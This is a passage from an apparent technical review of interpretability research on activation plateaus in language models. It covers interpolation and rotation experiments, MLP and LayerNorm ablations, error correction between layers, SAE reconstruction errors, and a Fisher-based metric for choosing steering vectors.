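Janiak and colleagues mention similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, with Gemma as a "notable exception", but give no further detail. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* later reported plateaus in six models, including Gemma-2-9B, using a different method. That method rotates activations after an early layer instead of interpolating between prompts, measures the response at the second-to-last layer because the last one behaves atypically, and takes the median over 30 five-token prompts. Gemma therefore appears to have plateaus under at least one measurement, but it is unclear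 whether the earlier exception was due to the model version or the method.

The later paper also defines a "plateau-breaking angle", the smallest rotation at which the response exceeds a threshold. For a pair of directions, the threshold is half the smaller of their two maximum responses. The shape of the curve before this angle shows whether there is a plateau, since a response that rose in a straight line would also cross the threshold.

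### What a straight curve can hide

Janiak and colleagues take the straight curves for similar prompts as a sign that both activations lie in the same stable region. But they also get straight curves from untrained models, which they conclude have no stable regions. Dividing by d(1) removes the size of the change, so a straight curve is consistent with either conclusion.

Suppose that interpolating between two similar prompts moves the output steadily by a total of 2, while interpolating between two dissimilar prompts moves it by 100. We would expect this small, steady change if the similar pair's activations share a plateau. But if the similar pair's output had moved steadily by 100, the relative curve would look the same, even though the two activations would have very different outputs and no plateau between them.

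Relative curves can also be misleading where they look flat. If the dissimilar pair's curve rises by only 5% over the first third of its path, it looks flat there, but the output has moved by 5, which is more than the similar pair's output moves over its entire path.

Deciding whether two activations share a plateau requires comparing the absolute d(1) with a stated tolerance. *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026), a proposal for a student thesis, defines a plateau using such a tolerance. The plateau of an activation a with tolerance r is the set of points that can be reached from a while the output stays less than r away from F(a). Formally, it is the connected part, containing a, of the set of all points whose outputs are less than r away from F(a).

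Under this definition, every continuous network has plateaus, including untrained ones, and a larger tolerance never gives a smaller plateau. Trained models differ from untrained ones in how the size of the plateau depends on r. If the output distance along a path stays below 5, jumps to 95 around the midpoint, and then hardly changes, any tolerance between 5 and 95 places the edge of the plateau close to the midpoint, so the network has a natural boundary there. If the distance instead rises in a straight line to 100, a tolerance of 10 puts the edge at a tenth of the path and a tolerance of 90 puts it at nine-tenths, so the boundary depends entirely on the tolerance the experimenter chooses.

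Shinkle and Heimersheim use a different relative measure. For an output x on a path whose endpoints have outputs A and B, it is

‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖).

This measure also ranges from 0 to 1 and stays the same if all distances double. Shinkle and Heimersheim point out that two outputs can be far apart and still have the same value, so they also measured the absolute distance between the outputs of successive points on the path. In GPT-2 Large, these distances suddenly grew at the same place where the relative curve jumped. This confirms that the change in output really is concentrated at the jump, at least for the pair of prompts they focus on.

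Janiak and colleagues also compared the most and least sensitive pairs in Qwen2-0.5B. They present the result as evidence that stable regions follow meaning, but the last token may explain it instead. Pairs whose relative curves never had a slope above 1.2 consistently shared the same last token, while pairs with a slope above 10 somewhere had different last tokens. The prompts in the first group are unrelated passages that happen to end in "the", "and" or a comma. After only one layer, the activation at the last position probably still depends mostly on the last token, so A and B are likely to be close together in these pairs. A short path would tend to give a straight curve whatever the passages mean.

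The finding suggests that activations for the same token in different texts rarely have a boundary between them at this early layer. The context stays fixed during the interpolation, so the finding does not show that the model makes similar predictions for the two original passages.

### Are plateaus the same as linear regions?

All activations in a linear region share the same affine map, but their outputs can differ a lot if that map is steep. A plateau is instead a set of activations with similar outputs, even if their local maps differ. Plateaus can also exist in networks with smooth activation functions, which have no exact linear regions.

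Janiak and colleagues compared the sizes of stable regions and polytopes in Qwen2-0.5B by counting gates that changed sign. Gates are numbers inside an MLP block that pass through a smooth version of ReLU and then scale other numbers, so a change of sign is roughly comparable to a ReLU neuron switching on or off. On a typical path, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer had different signs at the two ends, but the output curve usually had only one jump. They call this count a weak lower bound on the number of polytope boundaries the path crosses, because it covers only one layer and misses any gate that changes sign and then changes back.

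This shows that crossing one plateau boundary can switch very many gates. It is weaker evidence that a single plateau contains many linear regions, because the count compares only the endpoints and does not show where between them the gates switch. The last layer's gates respond to activations that earlier layers have transformed. If those activations hardly change until the jump, most of these gates may switch during the jump and few inside the plateaus.

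Shinkle and Heimersheim counted changes in neurons' states along the whole path and in every layer of GPT-2 Large. Because the model uses GELU, they defined a neuron's state by whether its output was above zero. They divided the number of neurons that changed state between successive points by the distance the MLP's input had moved. This density rose moderately at the plateau boundary in most layers, with no similar rise elsewhere or for a pair of prompts without plateaus. The result agrees with earlier findings that linear regions are smaller near the borders between classes.

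Plateaus very probably contain many linear regions, or their approximate equivalents. Qwen2-0.5B has 24 layers with 4,864 gates each, about 117,000 in total. In the random ReLU networks that Hanin and Rolnick studied, the distance to the nearest region boundary is about one divided by the number of neurons. Even if this estimate were wrong by a factor of a thousand for a transformer, a path that stays within a plateau for several units would cross many boundaries. Most of these crossings evidently change the output very little, so activations can compute similar outputs without sharing a linear region.

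### Activations assembled from SAE features

If a plateau surrounds any sensible combination of features, researchers should be able to build an activation from feature directions and find a plateau around it. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small with a sparse autoencoder, whose learned features they call latents. They started from natural activations, each of which had about 21 active latents on average, and built synthetic ones in two ways:

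- The simpler method replaced each active latent with another that is active about equally often, and kept the original strength.
- The structured method also chose latents so that their cosine similarities to the strongest one matched those in the natural activation.

One experiment used several types of activation, including natural activations and random ones with the same mean and covariance. It made 1,000 moves from each type towards randomly drawn points and recorded how far the activation could move before the output after the last layer changed by 20.

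Natural activations could move furthest. Activations from the structured method were about as robust as the random ones, and those from the simpler method were the least robust. The autoencoder's reconstructions of natural activations did have plateaus, so reconstruction error doesn't explain the result. Robustness seems to depend on which latents occur together and how strongly each is active. An activation can therefore consist entirely of directions the model uses and still be less robust than a natural one.

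A single threshold can't distinguish gradual changes from sudden ones. An output that drifts steadily and reaches 20 after 15 units gets the same score as one that stays nearly still and then jumps at 15 units. The test therefore shows that natural activations are less sensitive to small random moves than synthetic ones, but it doesn't show that synthetic ones have no boundary around them. Giglemiani and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic activations don't closely match the natural distribution of cosine similarities, and that they studied only one layer of one small model. A better way of making synthetic activations might produce ones with full plateaus.

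### Basins and barriers on a sphere

Finlayson and colleagues made the most extensive measurements in current models, using Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They rotated an activation through a full circle, passed every point through one or more layers, and computed the speed of the output, meaning how far it moves per unit of angle.

Speed avoids two problems with d(α). It does not require dividing by the total change, and it registers movement that distance from the starting output can miss. For example, if the output moves along a circle around F(A), its distance from F(A) stays constant and the curve looks flat, but the speed would be high.

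Natural activations lie in a basin of low speed, and speed peaks at about 90 degrees on either side. Finlayson and colleagues call these basins attracting because the layers draw points inside them together relative to the surrounding space. A basin can count as attracting even if distances inside it grow, for example when a layer doubles small distances inside the basin and multiplies those outside by five.

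The experiment compared natural activations with three kinds of synthetic ones. "Norm-matched" activations have random directions and realistic lengths. "Gaussian" activations come from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of natural activations. "Shuffled" activations take each coordinate from a different natural activation, which preserves the mean and variance of every coordinate but destroys the relationships between them. For a single layer, the speed profile did not distinguish natural activations from synthetic ones.

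A difference appeared when they drew the circle through two activations and passed it through several layers, such as layers 16 to 19 of Llama. Between two natural activations, the speed rose to a peak, which they call a barrier. Between two Gaussian or shuffled activations there was usually no barrier, and both lay in one shared basin. They measured how well the height of the barrier separates natural pairs from synthetic ones by computing the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen natural pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen synthetic pair, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation. On 128 new pairs of natural activations, the scores were:

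| Model | Natural against Gaussian pairs | Natural against shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.963 | 0.980 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 0.986 |

These scores are high, and the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one architecture because it appears in three model families. The results support the view that trained models keep unrelated natural activations apart but group many artificial ones together.

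The results agree only partly with those from GPT-2 small. Heimersheim and Mendel found no plateau around random activations, whereas Finlayson and colleagues found that Gaussian activations lie in a region of low speed that they share with one another. The studies used different models, layers and measures, so the findings may not really conflict. In both studies, natural activations each have their own region and synthetic ones do not, but whether synthetic activations are also fragile seems to depend on the measure used.

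Finlayson and colleagues found a second difference, in how the layers change an activation's length. Natural activations usually grow moderately from one layer to the next, and often lie at a small local peak of growth inside a wider zone where growth is low. Gaussian and shuffled activations lie in the same low-growth zone but away from the peak, and at many layers they shrink. At the best layers, a threshold on growth separated natural from Gaussian activations with an AUROC of 0.983 in Llama, 0.997 in OLMo and 0.965 in Qwen. Near the end of Llama and Qwen, the AUROC fell to 0.555 and 0.478, about the level of guessing.

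As synthetic activations pass through more layers, their growth rate gradually approaches that of natural activations. Finlayson and colleagues take this as a sign that the model corrects errors by moving the activations into more natural regions. This is plausible, but many different activations can have the same growth rate, so an activation that grows at the natural rate may still be unnatural in other ways.

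The growth profiles were similar whether or not the researchers removed the context, which is reassuring for that measure.

### Do layers pull activations together?

If plateaus arise because later layers bring nearby activations closer together, one might expect contraction in trained models but not in untrained ones. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports related measurements from 8 trained models and 156 runs with random weights. It reduces all the activations of a document at one layer to two numbers. The first measures how far the document's average activation lies from that of other documents, relative to the spread within the document. The second measures how many directions the activations within the document vary in.

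They then followed these two numbers from layer to layer and estimated whether small deviations from the typical course grow or shrink. The contraction rate was −0.022 per layer for untrained networks, so a deviation would nearly double over 30 layers. For trained networks the rate was 0.011, so a deviation would shrink to about 72% of its size over the same number of layers. The uncertainty range for the trained rate, 0.005 to 0.030, corresponds to a final size between 86% and 41%.

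The difference in sign fits the absence of sharp jumps in untrained models, but it is weak evidence about plateaus. Song and colleagues did not perturb individual activations, and two activations in a document could move far apart without changing the document's average or spread. Even if the rate applied to single activations, the contraction would be mild and would not by itself produce a plateau with sharp edges.

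*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) moved individual residual stream states to different points in a space spanned by the directions in which activations vary most, then checked whether later layers brought them back towards the average course of many activations. Recovery was most robust after moves at middle layers, and it varied with where the state had been moved. This looks like attraction, but a state can return towards the average course without producing the original activation's output. A model that sent every activation to the average would recover perfectly on this measure while losing all the information in the activations.

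### Points that no text produces

Almost all the activations on the paths in these experiments are synthetic. In an interpolation with 50 values of α, only the two endpoints come from real text. After the first layer, an activation at the last position probably depends mostly on the last token, and none of Qwen2's 151,936 tokens is halfway between "very" and "in". The sharp jump between them may therefore occur among activations that ordinary text never produces.

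A jump in such a place still matters to an experimenter who inserts or modifies activations, because an intervention can land there, but it matters less for predicting how the model treats real inputs. A wide plateau around a natural activation could also contain no other natural activation. The experiment would then show that the model tolerates noise, but not that it treats any two real inputs alike.

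The choice of pairs adds to this problem. Janiak and colleagues sampled unrelated excerpts, and Finlayson and colleagues sampled random positions from random documents, so most of the pairs were probably far apart. But researchers who cluster activations or look up nearest neighbours rely mainly on pairs of very similar activations. Finlayson and colleagues expect more complicated results for very similar activations, such as those of one token in slightly different contexts, which may lie along a low-dimensional surface.

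## Experiments that freeze or remove components to find what causes the boundaries

The proofs show that a small move can have a large effect when an attention head's scores are nearly tied or when normalisation acts on a short activation. Shinkle and Heimersheim tested whether either causes the plateau boundaries in trained models. In the 36-layer GPT-2 Large, they held parts of the network fixed while moving an activation from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The boundary remained with attention held fixed and without LayerNorm, but disappeared with the MLPs held fixed.

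Their prompts differed only in the last word, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". They moved the activation at that last position. They mostly studied one pair with plateaus and used a pair without plateaus for comparison.

### Sharpening over many layers

Shinkle and Heimersheim first looked for the layer where the boundary arises. They inserted the interpolated activations early in the model and recorded the response at every later layer. The plateaus became flatter and the boundary steeper with each layer. When they instead recorded only at the last layer and inserted the activations at later layers, the curves became smoother. They then moved both layers together, keeping the number of layers between them fixed. More layers in between gave a sharper boundary, although early layers sharpened it somewhat more than late ones.

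So no single layer creates the boundary on its own. Shinkle and Heimersheim propose that each layer's output changes slightly faster near the middle of the path than near its ends, and that these differences roughly multiply across layers. Suppose that each layer takes a point at a fraction s of the way between the two prompts' activations and moves it to 3s² − 2s³. The slope of this curve is greatest at the midpoint, where it is 1.5. Over five layers, a point that starts at 0.40 moves to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03, while a point that starts at 0.60 ends at 0.97. After all five layers, the slope at the midpoint is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6.

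The product of Lipschitz constants is usually a loose bound because different layers need not be steep in the same places. On this path they apparently are, so their amplification compounds.

### Freezing attention and MLP outputs

To separate the effects of the attention and MLP blocks, Shinkle and Heimersheim replaced each attention block's output at every point on the path with its average over the path. Any remaining variation in the response had to come from the MLPs and the copy of the activation that the residual stream carries forward. Freezing the attention outputs changed the curves little, but freezing the MLP outputs in the same way removed the plateaus completely.

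The first result shows that plateaus can form without variation in attention outputs. The second shows that they need variation in MLP outputs. The second result does not rule out a contribution from attention in the intact model, because freezing the MLPs also changes the inputs to later attention blocks. A head that would normally switch from one token to another may no longer reach the point where the two tokens' attention scores are equal.

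The test also uses relative distances, which do not show the size of the change. Attention could therefore account for much of the difference between the two predictions, even if the MLPs make the change sudden.

Shinkle and Heimersheim also computed the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of each MLP's Jacobian at every point on the path. In every layer, this norm had a clear peak where the output changed fastest. Neurons also switched on and off at a higher rate there. Both findings fit the idea that MLPs are relatively flat around each prompt's activation and steep in between.

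However, this norm adds up the sensitivity to moves in all directions, so an MLP could have a large norm while barely responding to moves along the path. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest measuring sensitivity along the path instead. They also found narrower peaks in deeper layers. Earlier layers have already pulled most points towards one end or the other, leaving only a few in between, so the peaks can be narrower there even if the steep region itself is not smaller.

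### Removing LayerNorm

To test the role of normalisation, Shinkle and Heimersheim used a modified GPT-2 Large from *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025). LayerNorm normally divides by the standard deviation of an activation's coordinates. Baroni and colleagues replaced this divisor with a constant, its average over a batch of text. The step then becomes an affine map, so the same move changes its output by the same amount whether it starts from a short or a long activation.

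Replacing every LayerNorm at once damaged the model beyond repair, so Baroni and colleagues replaced them one at a time, starting with those that feed the MLPs, and trained the model further after each replacement. GPT-2 Large needed 600 training steps in total. They also penalized differences in the standard deviations of activations at different positions, because large differences made training unstable.

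The modified model predicts text almost as well as the original:

| Version of GPT-2 Large | Loss on web text | Loss on a filtered version of the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.662 | 2.435 |
| Trained further, with LayerNorm | 2.624 | 2.507 |
| Trained further, without LayerNorm | 2.638 | 2.516 |

Lower loss is better. The Pile is a collection of texts from many kinds of sources. The middle row is the fairest comparison because that model had the same amount of extra training.

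Shinkle and Heimersheim found almost identical curves in this model, with a slightly less sharp boundary, so a transformer can have plateaus without normalisation. The experiment does not show whether normalisation helps to produce them in the ordinary GPT-2 Large. The modified model started with weights from a model trained with LayerNorm throughout, so LayerNorm may have helped to form its remaining boundaries. The MLPs may also have taken over part of LayerNorm's role during the extra training. A model trained from scratch without normalisation might behave differently.

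Normalisation may also contribute to the boundaries. In the ordinary model, Shinkle and Heimersheim found that the residual stream becomes shorter near the boundary. Normalisation amplifies moves perpendicular to the activation in inverse proportion to the activation's length. If an activation were 20% shorter at the boundary, the same small perpendicular move would change the next block's input by 25% more, making the response steeper there. A more direct test would keep the original weights and freeze only the normalisation divisors at their averages over the path.

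The extra training also changed the models in other ways. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's activation reached a length of about 3,600 with LayerNorm, but only about 300 to 500 without it. The share of attention heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55% to 45%. The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. These differences make it harder to isolate the effect of removing LayerNorm, although it is somewhat reassuring that the plateaus persisted.

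In a separate test, Baroni and colleagues also found evidence that normalisation is not the main source of non-linearity. They used gradients to estimate the effect of replacing one activation with another, which works well only if the downstream function is close to linear between the two. If normalisation were the main source of non-linearity, removing it should have improved these estimates, but it did not on 480 prompts in GPT-2 Small. They conclude that the errors probably come from other non-linear parts of the transformer.

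### Layers that partly undo each other

Later layers could create a plateau by cancelling small deviations. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that layers often cancel part of what the preceding layer added to the residual stream. They measured the total contribution of each layer's attention and MLP blocks to the stream, and compared these contributions across layers over about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, the contributions of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Contributions from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other.

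The MLPs seem to carry out these corrections. Their outputs tended to oppose the outputs of both the preceding attention block and the preceding MLP, while attention outputs were positively correlated with each other.

To test for a causal link, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied one layer's contribution by different factors and observed the next layer. Between 0 and 2, the next layer opposed the contribution more strongly as the factor increased, in a nearly linear relationship. At 0, some early layers added back part of the missing contribution. Above 2, the correction began to weaken. A correction that grows with small deviations but weakens for large ones could create a plateau with an edge. However, they measured the direction of one layer's response, so they did not show that the final output stays the same.

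Patrawala and colleagues also examined which directions a layer corrects. If J is the Jacobian of a layer's contribution, a small move v in the layer's input becomes approximately v + Jv in its output, so the move vanishes if Jv = −v. They computed the eigenvalues of the symmetrised matrix (J + Jᵀ)/2 and looked at the directions in which the preceding layer had written most. Where adjacent layers opposed each other, the eigenvalues clustered near −1 and 0.5, which suggests that the layer removes some directions and strengthens others. The eigenvalues had a single peak at 0 where adjacent layers did not oppose each other.

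An eigenvalue of −1 in the symmetrised matrix does not guarantee that the move disappears, because symmetrising discards any rotation. For example, if J sends (1, 0) to (−1, 5) and (0, 1) to (−5, −1), both eigenvalues of the symmetrised matrix are −1. But the move v = (1, 0) becomes v + Jv = (0, 5), which is perpendicular to v and five times as long.

Patrawala and colleagues did not find this mechanism in GPT-2, where researchers first observed plateaus, so it cannot be necessary for them. It may still contribute to plateaus in other models. In OLMo 7B, the opposition between layers was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. Janiak and colleagues found that boundaries in OLMo also sharpen during training, but this is weak evidence of a connection because many things change during training.

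Models can also dampen errors without this kind of opposition. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) injected faults into individual layers and measured accuracy on question-answering benchmarks. For a Phi model on the science benchmark ARC, accuracy was 81.3–82.2% when the fault was in one of the first 29 layers and 80.2–80.4% when it was in one of the last three. Phi is the other model family in which Patrawala and colleagues found no systematic opposition. The difference is small, but it fits the finding that plateaus depend on the number of layers remaining.

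Finlayson and colleagues likewise attribute error correction in language models mainly to the MLPs. They base this on their own observations and on the work of Shinkle and Heimersheim, so it is only partly independent confirmation. Natural activations kept their characteristic low-growth regions when the researchers removed the context, so these regions do not require attention to other text. But attention may still affect the boundaries when other text is present.

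### What a last-position test leaves out

Shinkle and Heimersheim's result about attention comes from only one model and a few prompt pairs. More importantly, they moved only the activation at the last position. Earlier positions cannot attend to it, so their keys and values stayed the same along the whole path. Attention could change only through the last position's own query, key and value. A prompt like "The house was big" also has very few earlier tokens to attend to.

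When a commenter on their post argued that attention could not cause plateaus because it only rotates its inputs and checks their alignment, they replied that softmax can produce a plateau by itself, since a token's weight changes quickly only when its score is nearly tied with another token's. They had not found attention to be responsible in the case they studied.

The commenter answered that softmax only sets how much of each token to include and does not apply a threshold to individual features. This is true, but attention could still cause the boundaries. When a head switches from one token to another, it replaces one value vector with another, which can change many features at once.

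The reply also mentioned a second source of non-linearity, the last token's attention score with itself. This score depends on the moving activation through both the query and the key, so if the input to the head changes linearly, the score before softmax changes quadratically. The last token's scores with earlier tokens depend on the moving activation only through the query, so they change linearly.

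Moving an activation at an earlier position would test more of what attention does. It would change a key and a value available to every later position, so a head at the last position could start or stop attending to that token even if its own query stayed the same. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* varied the position of the perturbation, and its main finding held, but it did not separate the effects of attention from those of the MLPs.

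The corrections between layers are another reason to expect context to matter. Patrawala and colleagues found that each token had about one more opposing pair of layers for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text. Opposition was also most frequent at numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning often depends on earlier tokens. They suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit the context. At "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next would remove all but the right one. They did not test this hypothesis. If it is correct, the MLP uses information from attention to select features, and a path that never changes the earlier text would miss much of that dependence.

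### Tasks that depend on attention

The importance of attention depends on which token differs. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studied how models combine the tokens of a split word by copying the output of individual blocks from one run into another. When two words shared their first token, copying the output of an early attention block at the second position closed only 1% of the gap between successful and failed reconstruction of the word, while copying the MLP output closed 53%. When the first tokens differed, attention accounted for most of the effect. Prompts that differ only in the last token resemble the first case, so it is unsurprising that Shinkle and Heimersheim found little role for attention.

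Other tasks require attention to choose between tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts it, so after "A B … A" it predicts B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) trained a model with two attention layers and no MLPs on a task of this kind, because MLPs were neither necessary nor useful for it. If such a model changed its answer suddenly as one moved the final token's activation from one item to another, MLPs could not be the cause, and the claim that boundaries come from MLPs would not hold for every transformer.

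*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) recounts earlier experiments in which removing induction heads from small attention-only models made the models worse at using context. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) removed all but two heads in the second layer of a small transformer, keeping one the same throughout and varying the other. Performance was higher when the second head more strongly favored the correct token over the incorrect ones. But these experiments compare whole heads, so they do not show whether the output changes suddenly along a path.

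Both gradual and sudden changes are plausible. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, found that induction heads can blend exact and partial matches, giving each a weight that grows exponentially with the number of matching tokens. If each extra matching token raises the score by 1, a three-token match gets 2.7 times the weight of a two-token match, so the head mixes the two. If it raises the score by 5, the factor is 148, and the head almost ignores the shorter match. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) argues that training pushes attention towards such concentrated weights, which would favour sudden switches.

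*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) comes closest to moving an activation at an earlier position, because it replaces a word inside the prompt with a mixture of two word embeddings. Along the path from "cats" to "dogs", models always treated the mixture as an animal, but whether they said that it meows depended on the proportions. Mixtures of Boolean operators behaved like "fuzzy" operators with intermediate truth values, so some answers changed gradually. The experiments did not freeze attention or MLPs, so they do not identify which component causes these changes. The obvious next step would be to repeat Shinkle and Heimersheim's freezing test on such mixtures, or on an induction task in a full-sized model.

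## Experiments that compare directions at equal distance

Two changes to an activation can have the same length but very different effects on the output, depending on their direction.

### SAE errors and random changes of the same size

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, replaced the residual stream at one layer of GPT-2 small with an SAE's reconstruction of it. He then repeated the run with random points at exactly the same distance from the original activations. Over about 2 million tokens, the reconstructions changed the next-token predictions much more, with an average KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

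SAEs' tendency to produce vectors that are too short doesn't explain the gap, because giving the original activation the reconstruction's length had almost no effect. Errors reinforcing each other across positions don't explain it either. When Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token, the reconstruction's divergence was still more than twice that of a random change of the same size. The gap wasn't uniform, though. Many reconstructions had about the same effect as a typical one of 500 random changes to the same activation, but many others had a far larger effect.

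Gurnee suggested that the random baseline might be at fault. The random changes were isotropic, meaning equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose that activations have 1,000 dimensions but vary in only 500, and that the other 500 don't affect the model's output. On average, half of an isotropic change's squared length would then lie in dimensions that have no effect, while an SAE error within the 500 that do would lose nothing. For small changes, KL divergence is proportional to squared length, so the SAE error would have twice the effect. A ratio of 4.5 would require about 78% of the dimensions to have no effect.

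In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the experiment with better baselines. They drew two random vectors from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations, and used the difference between them as the direction of the change. They also tried the difference between two real activations from unrelated text. Both kinds of change vary most in the directions where real activations vary most.

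With isotropic changes, they confirmed Gurnee's result. With the new baselines, the average KL divergence was generally much closer to that of the reconstructions, and nearly the same at layer 6. The match was worse at some other layers, so the baseline may not explain the whole gap. But it explains enough that we would not call SAE errors pathological on this evidence. Their effect is roughly what we would expect from a change that resembles the difference between two activations.

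Lee and Heimersheim also found long errors that barely changed the model's predictions. They tested "end-to-end" SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of the activation itself. One variant is also trained to preserve the activations at later layers. When they scaled the errors of these SAEs to different lengths, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. Two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. These errors evidently point in directions that have little effect on later layers, at least at lengths below about 50.

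### The dispute about sensitive directions

A similar problem affected an earlier result by Heimersheim and Mendel, who reported that GPT-2 small is especially sensitive in some directions. Moving an activation towards another natural activation changed the predictions sooner than moving it towards a random vector with matching mean and covariance. They used the direction between two natural activations as a rough substitute for feature directions, since it should contain only a few hundred features.

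Lee and Heimersheim pointed out that both of these directions subtract the original activation. If x is the original and x′ the target, a move that covers a fraction t of the distance arrives at

(1 − t)x + tx′.

Halfway from an activation x to a target activation, every feature of x has lost half its strength. The output may change because the model has lost this information, regardless of what the target adds. A fair test of feature directions should add something to x without removing x itself. Adding the difference between two other activations does this on average.

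Directions computed by subtracting the original activation did have larger effects, whether the target was natural or random. Once Lee and Heimersheim removed this component, differences between natural activations had almost the same effect as differences between random ones. They concluded that the subtraction had probably caused the earlier result. This is an inference from the disappearance of the effect, since both directions that Heimersheim and Mendel compared included the subtraction. Heimersheim and Mendel later added a note to their post saying they were less confident in it.

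The criticism may not explain the whole difference. Heimersheim and Mendel also saw it when they rotated activations, and rotation uses only the part of a direction perpendicular to the original activation. But they mostly showed curves for individual prompts, and the two kinds of direction looked less distinct when they compared the angles at which the KL divergence reached 0.5.

The choice of baseline matters for SAE features too. Lee and Heimersheim found that adding an inactive SAE feature always changed the predictions more than an isotropic change did. Compared with the better baseline, features from some SAEs changed the predictions more, and features from others changed them less. Features from SAEs that use fewer active features per activation had larger effects. These results are averages over many tokens, and they note that the pattern was less clear in individual curves.

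### Measuring distance by its effect

Instead of looking for a better random direction, one can measure the length of a step by how much it changes the output. For a small step v, the output changes by approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian of the downstream function. The squared length of this change is

‖Jv‖² = vᵀJᵀJv.

The matrix JᵀJ is the pullback metric, which measures a small step at the earlier layer by the Euclidean distance it moves the output.

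For example, suppose activations and outputs both have two coordinates, and the later layers multiply the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.2. Then JᵀJ has 4 and 0.04 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The steps (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are equally long, but the first moves the output by 0.2 and the second by 0.02. The steps that move the output by 0.02 form an ellipse that extends 0.01 from its center along the first coordinate and 0.1 along the second.

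Researchers who care about predicted probabilities can use KL divergence instead. In this case, let J be the Jacobian of the map from the activation to the final vector that the model converts into token scores. If w_y is the row of the output matrix for token y, the step v changes that token's score by w_y · Jv. Adding the same amount to every score would not change the probabilities, so only differences between the changes matter. For small steps,

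KL ≈ ½ Var(w_y · Jv) = ½ vᵀJᵀHJv,

where the variance weights each token by its current probability, and H is the Fisher matrix, the covariance of the rows w_y under those probabilities. Suppose that only two tokens are possible and that a step raises one score by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1. If both tokens have a probability of 0.5, the variance is 0.01 and the KL divergence is about 0.005. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence is about 25 times smaller. The same activation step can therefore matter less when the model is confident.

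*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this version of the metric in GPT-2 small. The metric's effective rank, which estimates how many directions carry most of its weight, had a median of 18 out of 768 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. If 18 directions shared all the weight equally, a small step along one of them would produce about 43 times the KL divergence that a step of the same length in a random direction would on average. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the median effective rank was between 3 and 6 out of 4,096, although this calculation covers only the 50 or so strongest directions.

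These measurements help to explain why isotropic noise was a poor baseline. Most of its length lies in directions that barely affect the prediction.

Wang and colleagues use the metric to choose steering vectors. Let q be the gradient of a concept's score with respect to the activation, so that a small step v changes the score by q · v. Among all steps that change the score by a chosen amount ρ, they look for the one with the smallest total effect on the prediction. If G = JᵀHJ is invertible, the solution is

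v = ρ G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q).

In the two-dimensional example, with JᵀJ in place of G, let q = (1, 1) and ρ = 0.1. The shortest step that changes the score by 0.1 is (0.05, 0.05), which moves the output by about 0.10. The formula gives a step of approximately (0.001, 0.099), which is about 40% longer but moves the output by only 0.02.

They tested the method by changing the form of predicted verbs, for example from "run" to "runs", and measuring unintended changes to the probabilities of other tokens. They compared the full method with a version that ignores the metric, at equal changes in verb form. Without the metric, the median unintended KL divergence was 1.30 times as high in GPT-2 small. At early and middle layers, it was 1.79 times as high in Llama-3-8B and 2.45 times in Qwen3-8B. At the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, the difference was not significant.

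The result shows that the metric is informative about longer steps, though the gains are modest and all the concepts are verb forms. The Qwen figure also comes from a limited set of cases, because the version without the metric reached at most 36% of its targets.

The metric is reliable only for small steps, since J and H both change as the activation moves. In a small artificial model, Wang and colleagues calculated how far a step could go before their formula for KL divergence was no longer guaranteed to be accurate. The steps they used were typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than that, depending on the configuration. The recommended direction was still almost identical to the best one, with a typical cosine similarity of at least 0.997. The metric can therefore still be useful for choosing a direction when it no longer reliably estimates the effect.

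Plateaus are an example of this limitation. If an output barely changes until the activation has moved a distance of 3 and then changes suddenly, the Jacobian at the starting point does not predict the jump. Describing the boundary requires measuring the output after larger moves.

### Why computing in superposition may require error correction

One theory predicts which larger moves should have an effect. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than their activations have dimensions. A d-dimensional space has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, write an activation as

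a = f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + … + f_mφ_m,

where each φ_k is a feature direction, m is larger than d, and each f_k is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. They assume that only a few features are present at once. A later layer can read off a feature by taking the dot product of a with a suitable vector, which should give a number close to f_k.

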